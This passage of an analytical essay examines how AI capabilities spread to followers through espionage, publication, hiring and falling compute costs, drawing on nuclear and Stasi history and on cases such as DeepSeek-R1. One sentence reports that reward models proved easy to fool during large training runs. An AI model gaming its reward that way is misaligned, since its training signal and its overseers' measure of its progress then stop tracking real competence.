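The American hydrogen bomb design that worked dates from 1951, after Fuchs had confessed to spying, and depended on compressing the fuel. Bethe wrote that a Soviet programme based on Fuchs's information must have failed in the same way as the earlier American design. Hirsch and Mathews suggest that the Soviets may have learned about the compression from the fallout of the first American hydrogen bomb test, which they could collect without a spy. British scientists did learn about it from fallout, after a Soviet test in 1955.

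An AI company's unpublished research presumably includes many ideas that will fail along with those that will work. A thief may copy all of them without knowing which will work, and could find out only from the company's later results.

### The Stasi and East German industry

The Soviet bomb is a single case, and historians can only judge how the project would have gone without espionage. East Germany allows something closer to a measurement. The Stasi, its state security ministry, kept a database of the scientific and technical information that informants sent from the West, which survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses that database to estimate how the spying affected East German industry.

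An earlier version of the paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), describes a database of 189,725 items from 2,968 informants, though the median informant supplied only four. Stasi staff had tagged each item with keywords, and the economists matched the most common keywords to 16 industrial sectors. An item tagged "Microcomputer", for example, counted towards electronics. About two-thirds of the items they could match to a sector concerned computers and electronics.

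They then looked at total factor productivity (TFP), which measures how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. In simplified form, they estimated, for each sector,

change in log(West German TFP ÷ East German TFP) = β × information received earlier + controls

If β is negative, the productivity gap tends to shrink after the Stasi receives more information about a sector. The controls include the initial gap and patent applications in both countries, which stand in for ordinary research.

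The Stasi may have sent informants to industries that were about to do well anyway, so the economists ran two tests to guard against this. One used only the information from informants who were already active when the period began. The other used cases in which an informant suddenly stopped reporting. Both gave slightly larger effects than the main estimate. The economists also found that East German spying had no effect on the productivity gap between West Germany and other rich countries.

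The published version of Glitz and Meyersson's study found that an increase of one standard deviation in information from espionage narrowed the productivity gap between East and West Germany by 7.3 percentage points, according to ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022). Glitz and Meyersson estimate that the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without espionage. Spread over two decades, that is about 0.7 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year.

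That was a good return from a few thousand informants, but East Germany remained far behind. The 2017 version estimates that West German productivity in 1989 was on average 189% higher than East German productivity. In electronics, where the Stasi tried hardest, the gap was 416% and would have been 562% without the spying. The 2017 version also found a much smaller overall effect than the published one. Without espionage, the average gap would have been only 6.3 percentage points larger, which would have lowered the ratio of East to West German productivity by about 2%. The direction of the effect seems fairly secure, but its size depends a lot on the method.

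A few high-quality pieces of information produced most of the benefit, and the sectors closest to the West German level gained the most. This fits Holloway's view that Soviet scientists could use the stolen material because they were already good. It also suggests that Chinese AI labs, which are only months behind, could make good use of whatever they stole.

But East Germany had few other ways to learn. Western countries restricted exports of advanced technology to the communist bloc, and East Germany had little of the trade, foreign investment and migration that usually spread know-how. A Chinese AI lab can read papers, download models and hire people who have worked abroad. Some of what it could steal would reach it anyway, so each stolen item should help it less than it would have helped an East German firm.

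### What stealing did to East German research

Glitz and Meyersson also found that espionage tended to crowd out East Germany's own research. Firms applied for fewer patents where more stolen information came in. Meyersson called spying a way to keep up but "not a strategy to become a world leader" (quoted in OODA Loop).

The historian Kristie Macrakis goes further and judges the Stasi's technical espionage a failure in the end, because good science needs an openness that secret work doesn't allow. Her best-known example is a one-megabit memory chip. In November 1986 the optics firm Carl Zeiss Jena, which had a Stasi office on its premises, asked for documents and samples to arrive in 1987. Informants didn't deliver the manufacturing information, a sample and the chip technology until between May and September 1988. East Germany had successfully copied an IBM mainframe years before, but Macrakis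 says its spying stopped making progress when it turned to advanced computing.

Chinese AI companies don't look much like East German ones in this respect. The Brookings analysts found real innovations in the companies' technical reports, which an industry relying mainly on theft would struggle to produce. That doesn't rule out stealing, since a lab can do original research and also use a rival's secrets.

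### Stolen weights and stolen methods

The most valuable things to steal from an AI company are the weights of a finished model and the methods for making one. RAND, an American research organisation, studied how to protect weights in 2024 (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues), and its *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to methods.

A follower can use stolen weights immediately, and they may also reveal some of the methods used to build the model. But the follower gets only that one model, with the abilities it had when it was stolen.

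Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its further training, as an example of the more lasting value of a method. Someone who stole this technique before it was published would have had no new model to run, but could have made all their later models more useful. They would still have needed compute, data and skilled engineers. A thief without these might sell the method to someone who had them.

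Methods vary widely in how easy they are to steal. Some fit into a few sentences, while others take tens of thousands of lines of code. A valuable method can be short. The central idea of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, can be explained in a conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that some methods give an advantage for only a few weeks before rivals find them or something better replaces them, while others may stay valuable for years.

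### The time that stolen methods could save

One can convert Aschenbrenner's estimate in *Situational Awareness*, that the labs' secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times more compute, into time. If stolen methods make the follower's compute *m* times as effective, and its effective compute would have grown by a factor of *g* each year anyway, then

time saved in years = log(m) ÷ log(g)

Like Aschenbrenner, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report a threefold yearly gain from better methods. They also report that the compute used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. Multiplying the two gives a *g* of 15. If a follower improves only its methods, *g* is 3.

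| Stolen methods are worth | Months saved if compute grows fivefold a year | Months saved if compute doesn't grow |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times the compute | 5 | 12 |
| 10 times the compute | 10 | 25 |
| 100 times the compute | 20 | 50 |

The table's figures are upper limits because they make no allowance for stolen methods the follower would have discovered itself in the meantime. Even so, Aschenbrenner's range is ten months to about four years, which covers the estimates for the Soviet bomb. Theft is worth more to a follower whose chip supply has stopped growing, provided it has enough chips to apply the methods.

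The lag in 2026 suggests that the secrets Chinese labs still lack are worth less than Aschenbrenner expected. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a follower eight months behind has about a sixth as much as the leader. That gap includes the follower's disadvantage in chips, so it can't also be missing methods worth 100 times the compute. Either the American labs' secrets were worth less than he forecast, or Chinese labs have already obtained or rediscovered most of them.

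One of Aschenbrenner's more specific forecasts is easier to check. He thought developers would soon run out of text for pre-training, and that no amount of compute would then produce a better model without new methods. He expected American labs to find these methods in areas such as reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own successful attempts, and thought China would be stuck if it couldn't get them.

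OpenAI released o1, the first widely known model of this kind, in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and published an account of how it used reinforcement learning. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) describes R1 as a competitor to o1, then OpenAI's best model. The breakthrough that Aschenbrenner most wanted to protect therefore gave American labs a public lead of about four months.

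DeepSeek may have had stolen information, but theft isn't needed to explain its result, because o1's release had shown everybody that the approach worked. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list the idea of a reasoning model among those that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. After DeepSeek's publication, no other follower needed to steal the basic recipe.

### How quickly a stolen model ages

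The case of Kimi K3 and Mythos Preview gives a rough estimate of how much time a follower can save by stealing weights. By scaling01's figures, stealing the weights of Mythos Preview on launch day would have saved Moonshot about eight months. By the time K3 came out, a theft would have saved less than five. Each month that a thief waits reduces the time saved by about a month.

A stolen model also becomes outdated as the leader builds better ones. Stronger American models appeared in the autumn, so a follower that had stolen Mythos Preview and couldn't build anything better would have had to steal another model within months to keep up. It would also have needed chips, because the number of copies a country can run depends on its compute.

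The stolen model might still have been worth more than its head start, because a lab could study it, adapt it or use it to help train a successor. But even Aschenbrenner conceded in 2024 that stealing GPT-4 without the methods behind it wouldn't do much for China. He wanted labs to protect their methods immediately, because they were already developing the ones that would lead to AGI. He also wanted them to start work early on protecting weights, because that security would take years to build.

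### Stealing an automated researcher

Aschenbrenner most feared the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself. Such a model would become outdated more slowly than other stolen models, or not at all, because the thief could use thousands of copies to improve it.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a theft of roughly this kind. Chinese spies have been stealing methods from a fictional American company, OpenBrain, for some time, but they expect to get perhaps only one chance to steal its weights before it tightens security. Chinese leaders therefore have to decide whether to take the current model or wait for a better one and risk being shut out. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, a model that roughly triples how fast OpenBrain improves its methods.

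Waiting to steal a model makes sense if models become more useful for research with each generation. A model that speeds up research by a tenth would save the thief about a month over a year, while one that triples the speed would let the thief do three years of research in one. The gain would be smaller in practice because research also needs compute for experiments, and a country short of chips would have to divide them between running the stolen model and testing its ideas. The scenario illustrates how a theft might go and why spying that saves only months today could be worth much more later, but it is not evidence that a theft is likely.

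In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner gives two answers to people who say the United States would stay slightly ahead even if its secrets leaked. The first is that China could win with equal methods if it outbuilt the United States. The second is that a lead of one or two months, instead of one or two years, would leave no time to slow down and make the most advanced systems safe. The second answer holds even if the follower never overtakes, so a government could reasonably care about theft even if it accepts that a rival would reach AGI without it.

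### Whether companies could prevent it

*Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a LessWrong essay, argues that AI companies are far from being able to keep out a determined state, and that doing so would slow their research a lot. Aschenbrenner reports a security expert's estimate that China could probably steal the weights of an AGI if this were its top priority, even after a crash programme by the company to improve its security. The expert thought that only something close to a government project would make the theft unlikely to succeed.

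Methods are harder to protect than weights in one way, because they exist in documents, code and people's heads throughout a company, whereas weights can stay on a few guarded servers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend giving each employee access only to what they need, with stricter separation at each higher level of security. At the strictest levels, they expect companies would have to limit researchers' travel and communication and may need government help.

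Aschenbrenner was hopeful that labs could keep their methods secret. He pointed out that some trading firms keep their advantage even though an employee could give away their secrets in an hour's conversation. He guessed that only dozens of people at a lab need to know the important details of a given breakthrough. He also thought the United States would be better off if a company kept its secrets and worked at 90% of its former speed than if it worked at full speed and lost them all.

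### The case of Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft from an American AI company involved computing infrastructure rather than model weights or training methods in the narrow sense. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023 while making plans with Chinese technology companies. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the material described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that links thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Ding told potential investors that he could build such a machine by copying and modifying Google's technology.

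In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The FBI called this the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. In August, however, the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding intended or knew that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

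The stolen material could in principle have saved a Chinese company years of engineering, since Google had spent a long time developing its chips and the systems around them. But the company would also have needed a factory able to make the chips, and public accounts of the case don't describe a working supercomputer based on the material. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", so the case is weak evidence of what a capable intelligence service could do.

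The shortage of proven cases is only weak evidence that theft is rare, because successful spies avoid detection. British and American investigators identified Fuchs only in 1949, years after he had sent his most useful reports, and economists could measure the Stasi's work only because East Germany had collapsed. Recorded Future considers it almost certain that China will keep using economic espionage to pursue AGI. If Chinese labs have already benefited from it, their lag without theft would be longer than the measured one. How much longer depends on how much they could have learned lawfully in the same time.

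## How knowledge about AI spreads without spies

A Chinese lab can read an American rival's paper, run any code that comes with it and try the product, all on the day the paper appears. A government that wanted an atomic bomb in 1945 had only newspapers, libraries and the post, but it could still learn a surprising amount. Two American documents show roughly how much.

### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released an account of how it had made the atomic bomb. The physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth wrote it for General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that Groves expected his scientists to scatter after the war and to talk. A public report would let them discuss anything in it, and would let the government prosecute anyone who revealed the key secrets it left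 out.

The Smyth Report described how the Americans had separated uranium, built reactors and made plutonium, but it didn't mention implosion. One reason for including a fact was that 15 competent scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. So Groves published largely what a follower could soon have learned anyway. Some critics at the time thought he was protecting the wrong things. The report told readers which ways of making bomb material had worked, and anyone who tried those methods would learn the details along the way.

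Ord thinks the report would have helped many countries a great deal. The Soviets got less out of it because their spies had already sent them much of the same information. But they did learn from it that by-products of the nuclear reaction had nearly stopped the big American reactors from working. A sentence in the first edition said this. Groves's staff removed it from the next edition, and Soviet readers who compared the two versions line by line noticed the cut.

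Other valuable information was public for years before the Soviets noticed it. American physicists published their discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. Ord reports that Soviet physicists found the article three years later, and only because espionage had drawn their attention to plutonium.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In May 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons, began to test how far a newcomer could get in designing a bomb from open sources alone. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) describes the test, which was named for whichever country would get the bomb next. Livermore asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to spend half their time designing a bomb with a "militarily significant yield". Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn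 left the following year. None of them had worked on weapons before, and Selden couldn't remember ever having heard of implosion.

The designers could use any unclassified source. If they wanted an experiment done, they described it in writing, and a committee of senior Livermore staff wrote back with an answer. The National Security Archive (2025) explains that the laboratory insisted on writing because the designers could have told from a surprised expression whether they were on the right track.

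The team had a first complete design for a plutonium implosion bomb by December 1965. They expected to finish in another month or two, but their next calculations led them to what they called a completely new level of understanding, and they did not submit the final design until September 1966. They completed their report that December, after three person-years of work. Livermore tested the bomb hypothetically in April 1967, and Frank told Dobson that a real one would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

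The government first released the study's summary in the 1990s, and it drew wide attention in 2003. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, describes it as an official finding that there were essentially no secrets left in designing nuclear weapons. That is fair about design, but the bomb was almost 20 years old at the time of the experiment. The designers pointed out that they had known a bomb was possible and could read two decades of work on explosives, shock waves and reactors. They saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb, a newer weapon, without test explosions. A nation that wants to stay within months of the leader in AI has much less literature to work from.

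Not just any three physicists would have been good enough. Frank put the designers in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. But most researchers rely on having colleagues to argue with, and the designers had to work without them.

### What a design on paper leaves out

Under the rules, the designers assumed that any material was available in any shape. A real country would have had to make the plutonium, which Livermore expected to be its largest expense. The laboratory roughly estimated $60 million for a reactor and the plants around it, plus about $10 million a year for several hundred staff and 100 tons of uranium. Uranium and industry had also determined how fast the Soviet project moved.

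The design also had weaknesses that only people with experience would notice. Two Livermore physicists who reviewed it, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, had better computer programs than the designers and got different numbers. They judged that the designers' confidence in the bomb's expected yield was unwarranted.

An AI method is also useless without the means to carry it out, but a lab can test on a small model whether it helps in hours or days, whereas the Nth Country designers never found out for certain whether their bomb would explode.

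### Papers and code

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, in May 2020, but did not release the weights. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier, traces how others came to make similar models. DeepMind had a better one, Gopher, after seven months. Meta made the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3. Its model, OPT-175B, appeared after 23 months and scored about 2% lower than GPT-3 on average.

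The GPT-3 paper gave the architecture, the training process and the settings a developer must choose before training. Cottier estimates that knowing all the settings saves a replicator about 8% of the compute. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, reused the settings for a smaller model and saved about a month. It lost about two months because nobody had released suitable training code, and another month for lack of data. Meta, which had more people and money, lost about two weeks to missing code. These figures are rough, but they suggest that published details save weeks or months and that followers with more people and money need them less.

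Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computers. Cottier thinks they lacked the insight that large language models were so useful and would improve so predictably with size. If OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and on scaling, he thinks someone else would have discovered the same thing in about six months, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months. DeepMind was quick partly because it was already interested in scaling. Google's own researchers had paid less attention to it and took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3.

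### Staff who move, and conversation

Cottier found that compute was the main obstacle to making a model like GPT-3, followed by expertise. A team needed at least two years of combined experience in training models with billions of weights, including finding the faults that ruin a large run. Companies can hire people with this experience. Anthropic's founders, for example, included several of the people who had built GPT-3 at OpenAI, so the company had little need for the published GPT-3 paper.

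Hiring between countries probably helps the United States more than China. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the pay of junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. But even a few who return could help China a lot, since one person who knows what worked can tell a whole lab.

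Few conversations are recorded, so it is hard to tell how much they help knowledge spread. The Nth Country designers, who had offices inside a weapons laboratory, wrote down every overheard remark that might have helped them. They observed that these remarks counted as possible leaks, and were worth thinking about, only because the speakers knew how the weapons worked.

A researcher from a leading AI lab can reveal useful information just by reacting when an acquaintance describes an idea and asks whether it sounds promising. Suppose a follower has eight equally plausible methods, only one of which works, and each takes a month to test. Testing them one at a time takes four and a half months on average to find the one that works. If the researcher's bored expression lets the follower rule out half of them, the average falls to two and a half months.

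### Proof that something is possible

Ord counts the feasibility of atomic weapons among the most important secrets of the war, although it is a single bit of information. Governments didn't know whether a bomb would take years or decades, and a government that spent too little would lose its money and get nothing. A project that costs $2 billion and would be worth $10 billion is a bad bet if it has a 10% chance of success, but a very good one once somebody else has succeeded. The Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately after the bombing of Hiroshima, which an article from the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, calls "the great disclosure".

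Three AI cases show followers starting from different amounts of information.

| Follower | Months after the leader | What the leader had disclosed | What the follower had to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, after GPT-3 | 23 | Architecture, settings, training process | Training code and data |
| RoseTTAFold, after AlphaFold 2 | 7 | The general design | Exact architecture, training objectives and methods |
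| DeepSeek-R1, after o1 | 4 | Large-scale reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning | The algorithm, rewards, data and order of stages |

AlphaFold 2 is DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind showed its results in late 2020 but did not publish the method until 15 July 2021. On the same day, a small academic team published RoseTTAFold, a system for the same task. Epoch AI reads the average scores off a chart as about 80% for RoseTTAFold and 90% for AlphaFold 2, so the academics came close but did not catch up. RoseTTAFold may have used about half as much compute (1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP against 3 × 10²¹), but Epoch guesses that AlphaFold 2 was still the more efficient design.

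The leader, OpenAI, disclosed even less about its reasoning model o1. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" taught the model to think productively using a chain of thought, which is reasoning the model writes out before it answers. The report gave impressive scores, but OpenAI didn't publish the algorithm.

DeepSeek's researchers already had a suitable one. They had published it in February 2024, seven months before o1. For each question the model writes a group of answers, 16 in R1's case, and each answer *i* gets a reward *r*. The algorithm then calculates

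advantage of answer *i* = (*r*ᵢ − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of rewards in the group

and adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely. If four of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

DeepSeek still had to discover how little else the model needed. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, that learned without human examples of reasoning. DeepSeek used a simple program to check its answers to mathematics and coding problems, because reward models (neural networks that grade answers) had proved easy to fool in large training runs. R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its writing was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added further stages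 of training to produce R1.

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, and its self-described speculative guess for OpenAI's o1 is 4 × 10²⁵. The guess assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used relatively little compute on the later stages. If these figures are right, DeepSeek followed four months after o1 was announced, with a tenth of the compute. The true lag was probably longer, since OpenAI must have had o1 working for some time before the announcement. Epoch also reports a rumour that Anthropic had reimplemented the idea about two weeks after the announcement.

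In these cases, the follower that knew the most took the longest. Meta's project lasted about 78 days, so most of the 23 months had passed before it began. The timing of a capable developer's decision to try seems to have mattered more than how much published information it had. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because followers were more experienced and better equipped by 2024 than in 2020, and because people tend to remember successful replications more than failed ones, such as EleutherAI's attempt to replicate GPT-3.

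Because DeepSeek published its method, other groups could start reproducing it at once. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (April 2025) lists several attempts, including TinyZero, a low-cost version from the University of California, Berkeley, and a project with small models at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. These groups read DeepSeek's paper, tried the method and released their own results in less than three months. In the 1940s, Soviet physicists took three years to notice the article on neptunium.

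### Knowledge that documents don't contain

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a well-known case that there are limits to what people can learn from documents. Tacit knowledge is what people learn by practice and can't fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that designing nuclear weapons depends on it so much that the world could partly lose the ability to make them if designers stopped working and trained no successors.

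Frank expressed a similar view in a briefing on the Nth Country Experiment, quoted by the National Security Archive. He said that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about a bomb, but that most technical people would think understanding much harder to transfer.

The three beginners in the experiment did design a bomb, but the rule about materials spared them the work that requires the most practical skill. They also spent most of a year acquiring an understanding they hadn't known they lacked. The result suggests that able newcomers can develop tacit knowledge for themselves, given time and a real problem to work on.

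Training a large model takes tacit knowledge too. For example, researchers have to sense when a run is going wrong or which small-scale results will hold for a larger model. But unlike the skill of shaping explosives, much of this know-how can be turned into code that others can download and use without fully understanding it. Meta and EleutherAI both relied on Megatron-LM, free software that divides a huge model among thousands of chips.

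The need for tacit knowledge would be a serious obstacle for a country that had never trained a large model, but it is less of one for China, whose developers have been training them for years.

Tacit knowledge slows a follower down whether or not it steals, because a spy who copies documents doesn't get what was never written in them. It also makes experienced people more valuable than files. The importance of tacit knowledge is therefore an odd reason to think that a follower must steal.

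### Why stealth fighters are hard to copy

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli make a related argument about whole weapon systems in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019). Before the First World War, Germany fairly quickly built battleships that rivalled Britain's. China has found it much harder to match American stealth fighters, even with cyber-espionage. The American F-22 entered service in 2005, and China's J-20 only in 2017.

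Gilli and Gilli argue that weapons have become harder to imitate because they are vastly more complex. A modern fighter has a huge number of parts that affect one another in ways nobody can fully predict, so a change that solves one problem often causes another. Knowledge of how to make the parts work together is spread across large organisations and applies mainly to the system they built. Gilli and Gilli conclude that this complexity has outweighed any help imitators got from globalisation and better communications.

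Their argument fits the data centres and chip factories behind AI better than it fits the models. The most successful language models have similar architectures, and training sets their billions of weights, so developers don't have to design each one. Developers can also cheaply try many variations and measure whether each one works. The lag appears to be less than a year for AI models, compared with about 12 years for the fighters.

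Models may be getting harder to imitate, though. Epoch AI, drawing on the researcher Nathan Lambert, points out that a model usually needs large-scale practice by trial and error to reason well in many settings, so a lab has to build the practice environments and the systems that run them. This work is closer to the engineering that Gilli and Gilli describe. The need for it might be one reason Chinese models were further behind on long hacking tasks than on short ones in 2026, but a shortage of compute could also explain that.

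### When the leaders stop publishing

In 2022 Cottier gave a 70% probability that the top three language model developers, then Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would publish less on average. OpenAI soon did. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture, data and training method, much of which OpenAI had disclosed for GPT-3.

Secrecy about methods must slow followers somewhat, because they have to run experiments that a paper would have made unnecessary. This is hardest for those with few chips. But o1 shows that others can follow a leader that discloses very little. Followers can also learn from silence. In 1940 Soviet scientists worked out that the Americans must be building a bomb, because the names of prominent physicists and chemists had begun to disappear from the journals.

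Hiding that a breakthrough exists slows rivals more than hiding how it works. DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020 and published nothing about it for a year, so rivals didn't know that anyone had surpassed GPT-3. Cottier thinks this delay, and a shorter one before the GPT-3 paper, probably slowed the spread of such models significantly. A company can't easily hide a product it wants to sell, but it could hide a system it used only for its own research. A follower would then have neither a paper nor proof that such a system was possible.

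### Knowledge flows both ways

Epoch AI doubts that copying the leaders' ideas can make up for a roughly tenfold shortage of compute, the disadvantage it considers for Chinese labs. Even a follower that understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu also still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could simply copy what worked.

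The leaders can copy the followers as well. DeepSeek's paper was as useful to OpenAI and Google as to anyone in China, and these companies could try its ideas with far more chips. Epoch AI therefore doubts that the spread of ideas gives labs with less compute much of an advantage. This is a problem for a follower that hopes to overtake the leader, because any discovery it publishes may help the leader more. It is less of a problem for a follower that only wants to stay close, since the leader already knows most of what that follower needs to learn.

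A follower could know everything the leader knows and still be behind. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a country with the same methods but a tenth of the compute would trail by about ten months, which is longer than most lags measured in 2026. Unless the compute gap is smaller than Epoch AI assumes, Chinese labs either know nearly everything that matters or are making up the difference some other way.

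## Why matching a capability costs less than reaching it first

The estimate that a country with a tenth of the leader's compute would trail by ten months assumes that better methods make compute three times as effective each year. But a follower only has to match an existing capability, and the compute needed for that may fall much faster than threefold a year. If so, a shortage of compute delays a follower less than estimated, and theft is needed to explain less of its progress.

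### What imitation costs in other industries

Economists measured the cost of imitation long before language models existed. In *Imitation Costs and Patents*, Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981) collected figures on 48 new products from American chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. They compared what each product cost its inventor with what it cost a rival to imitate lawfully, counting everything from research to building a plant and starting sales. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products. For the other 14, the economists relied on the inventing firms' estimates.

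On average, imitation cost 65% as much as the original innovation and took 70% as long. But for about half of the products, the cost ratio was either below 40% or above 90%, according to Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. About one product in seven cost at least as much to imitate as to invent, often because the inventor had specialised know-how that its patents didn't reveal.

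The 70% is counted from when the imitator begins its own research, so it is not the lag behind the original product. If a product took 20 months to develop, a rival that started work on launch day would be 14 months behind, and one that started a year before the launch would be two months behind. AI labs nearly always have such an early start, since they are already building their own next model when a competitor's comes out.

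Patents didn't slow imitators much. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, found that rivals imitated about 60% of the patented products within four years, and the firms estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by only 11%. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation cheaper, because the inventor would have had to disclose what it was keeping secret. AI labs also rely mainly on secrecy, so this result slightly supports Aschenbrenner's view that secrets are worth guarding.

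### Catching up and advancing the frontier

The cost of matching an AI result keeps falling after someone first achieves it. Training software to sort photographs into categories with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*). Some of that saving came from cheaper chips. To exclude chip prices, researchers count the computing operations (FLOP) in a training run instead of the dollars.

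Catch-up algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to match a capability level that someone has already reached. If the first model to reach a level took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and another developer matches it a year later with 10²⁴, catch-up progress is tenfold. The name is a bit misleading, because the measure also includes gains from better training data.

Algorithmic progress at the frontier is the improvement that better methods bring to the best capability anyone can reach with a given amount of compute. It is harder to measure because researchers would need to know what the methods of, say, 2018 could have achieved with the computers of 2025. Nobody trains a giant model with outdated methods to find out, so researchers usually extrapolate from smaller models.

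Catching up could well be faster than advancing the frontier. Unlike the first developer to reach a capability level, a follower knows that the level is attainable, may know roughly how the leader got there, and can use existing models to produce training data.

### From threefold to sixfold

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and looked at each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word in a standard set of texts. In simplified form, they assumed that

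loss = A ÷ (effective weights)^α + B ÷ (effective training text)^β

where A, B, α and β are constants that they estimated from the data. The effective amounts grow exponentially from year to year even if the real ones don't, and this growth represents better methods. They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a fall of about three times a year.

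The estimate covers pre-training only. It leaves out post-training, including the reinforcement learning behind o1 and R1, so it probably understates recent progress.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used capability scores that combine many benchmarks, on an earlier version of the ECI's scale. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on it and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They assumed that

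capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way. Only three suitable families were available, all of them Meta's Llama models, and these gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

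The estimate of k, the factor of yearly decline, is weak because it rests on only 12 models. It is a fourfold fall using only the Llama 2 family and a twentyfold fall using only Llama 3.1. With statistical uncertainty included, k ranges from 1, which means no fall, to 50.

In an appendix, Ho, Denain and colleagues also tried a more direct method. They grouped models into narrow bands of capability and tracked the least compute anyone had used to reach each band. The median fall was about tenfold a year, but individual bands ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and they considered the method quite unreliable. In one example of the problem, GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, came out a month later and used about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold fall every month would be a fall of more than 200 million-fold in a year.

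### The estimate of 16 to 60 times

An analysis posted on LessWrong in December 2025 relies on the direct method and takes the result more seriously. Its author used models from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute, and their scores on the Artificial Analysis index, which then averaged ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores (5, 10, 15 and so on), the calculation went like this:

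1. List every model that reached the score, in order of release.
2. Keep only those that used less compute than all the earlier ones.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of their compute over time.

The slope of each line shows how much the compute needed falls each year. The median fall was 16-fold, and an average weighted toward the better-documented scores was 57-fold, which the author rounds to 60. At these rates, the compute needed halves every two to three months.

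Two of Alibaba's models served as a check. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher on the benchmarks, with about one-eleventh of the training compute (7.8 × 10²³ FLOP against 8.6 × 10²⁴). At that rate, the compute needed for the same performance would fall nearly 50-fold a year.

But the newer model reasons at length before it answers. It produced about 60 million tokens on the index's tests, against 8.5 million for the older one, and the author estimated the cost at roughly $38, against $3.40. So Alibaba had partly shifted the computing burden from training the model to using it. This is a problem for a follower that is short of chips, because it needs the extra computing power every time somebody uses the model.

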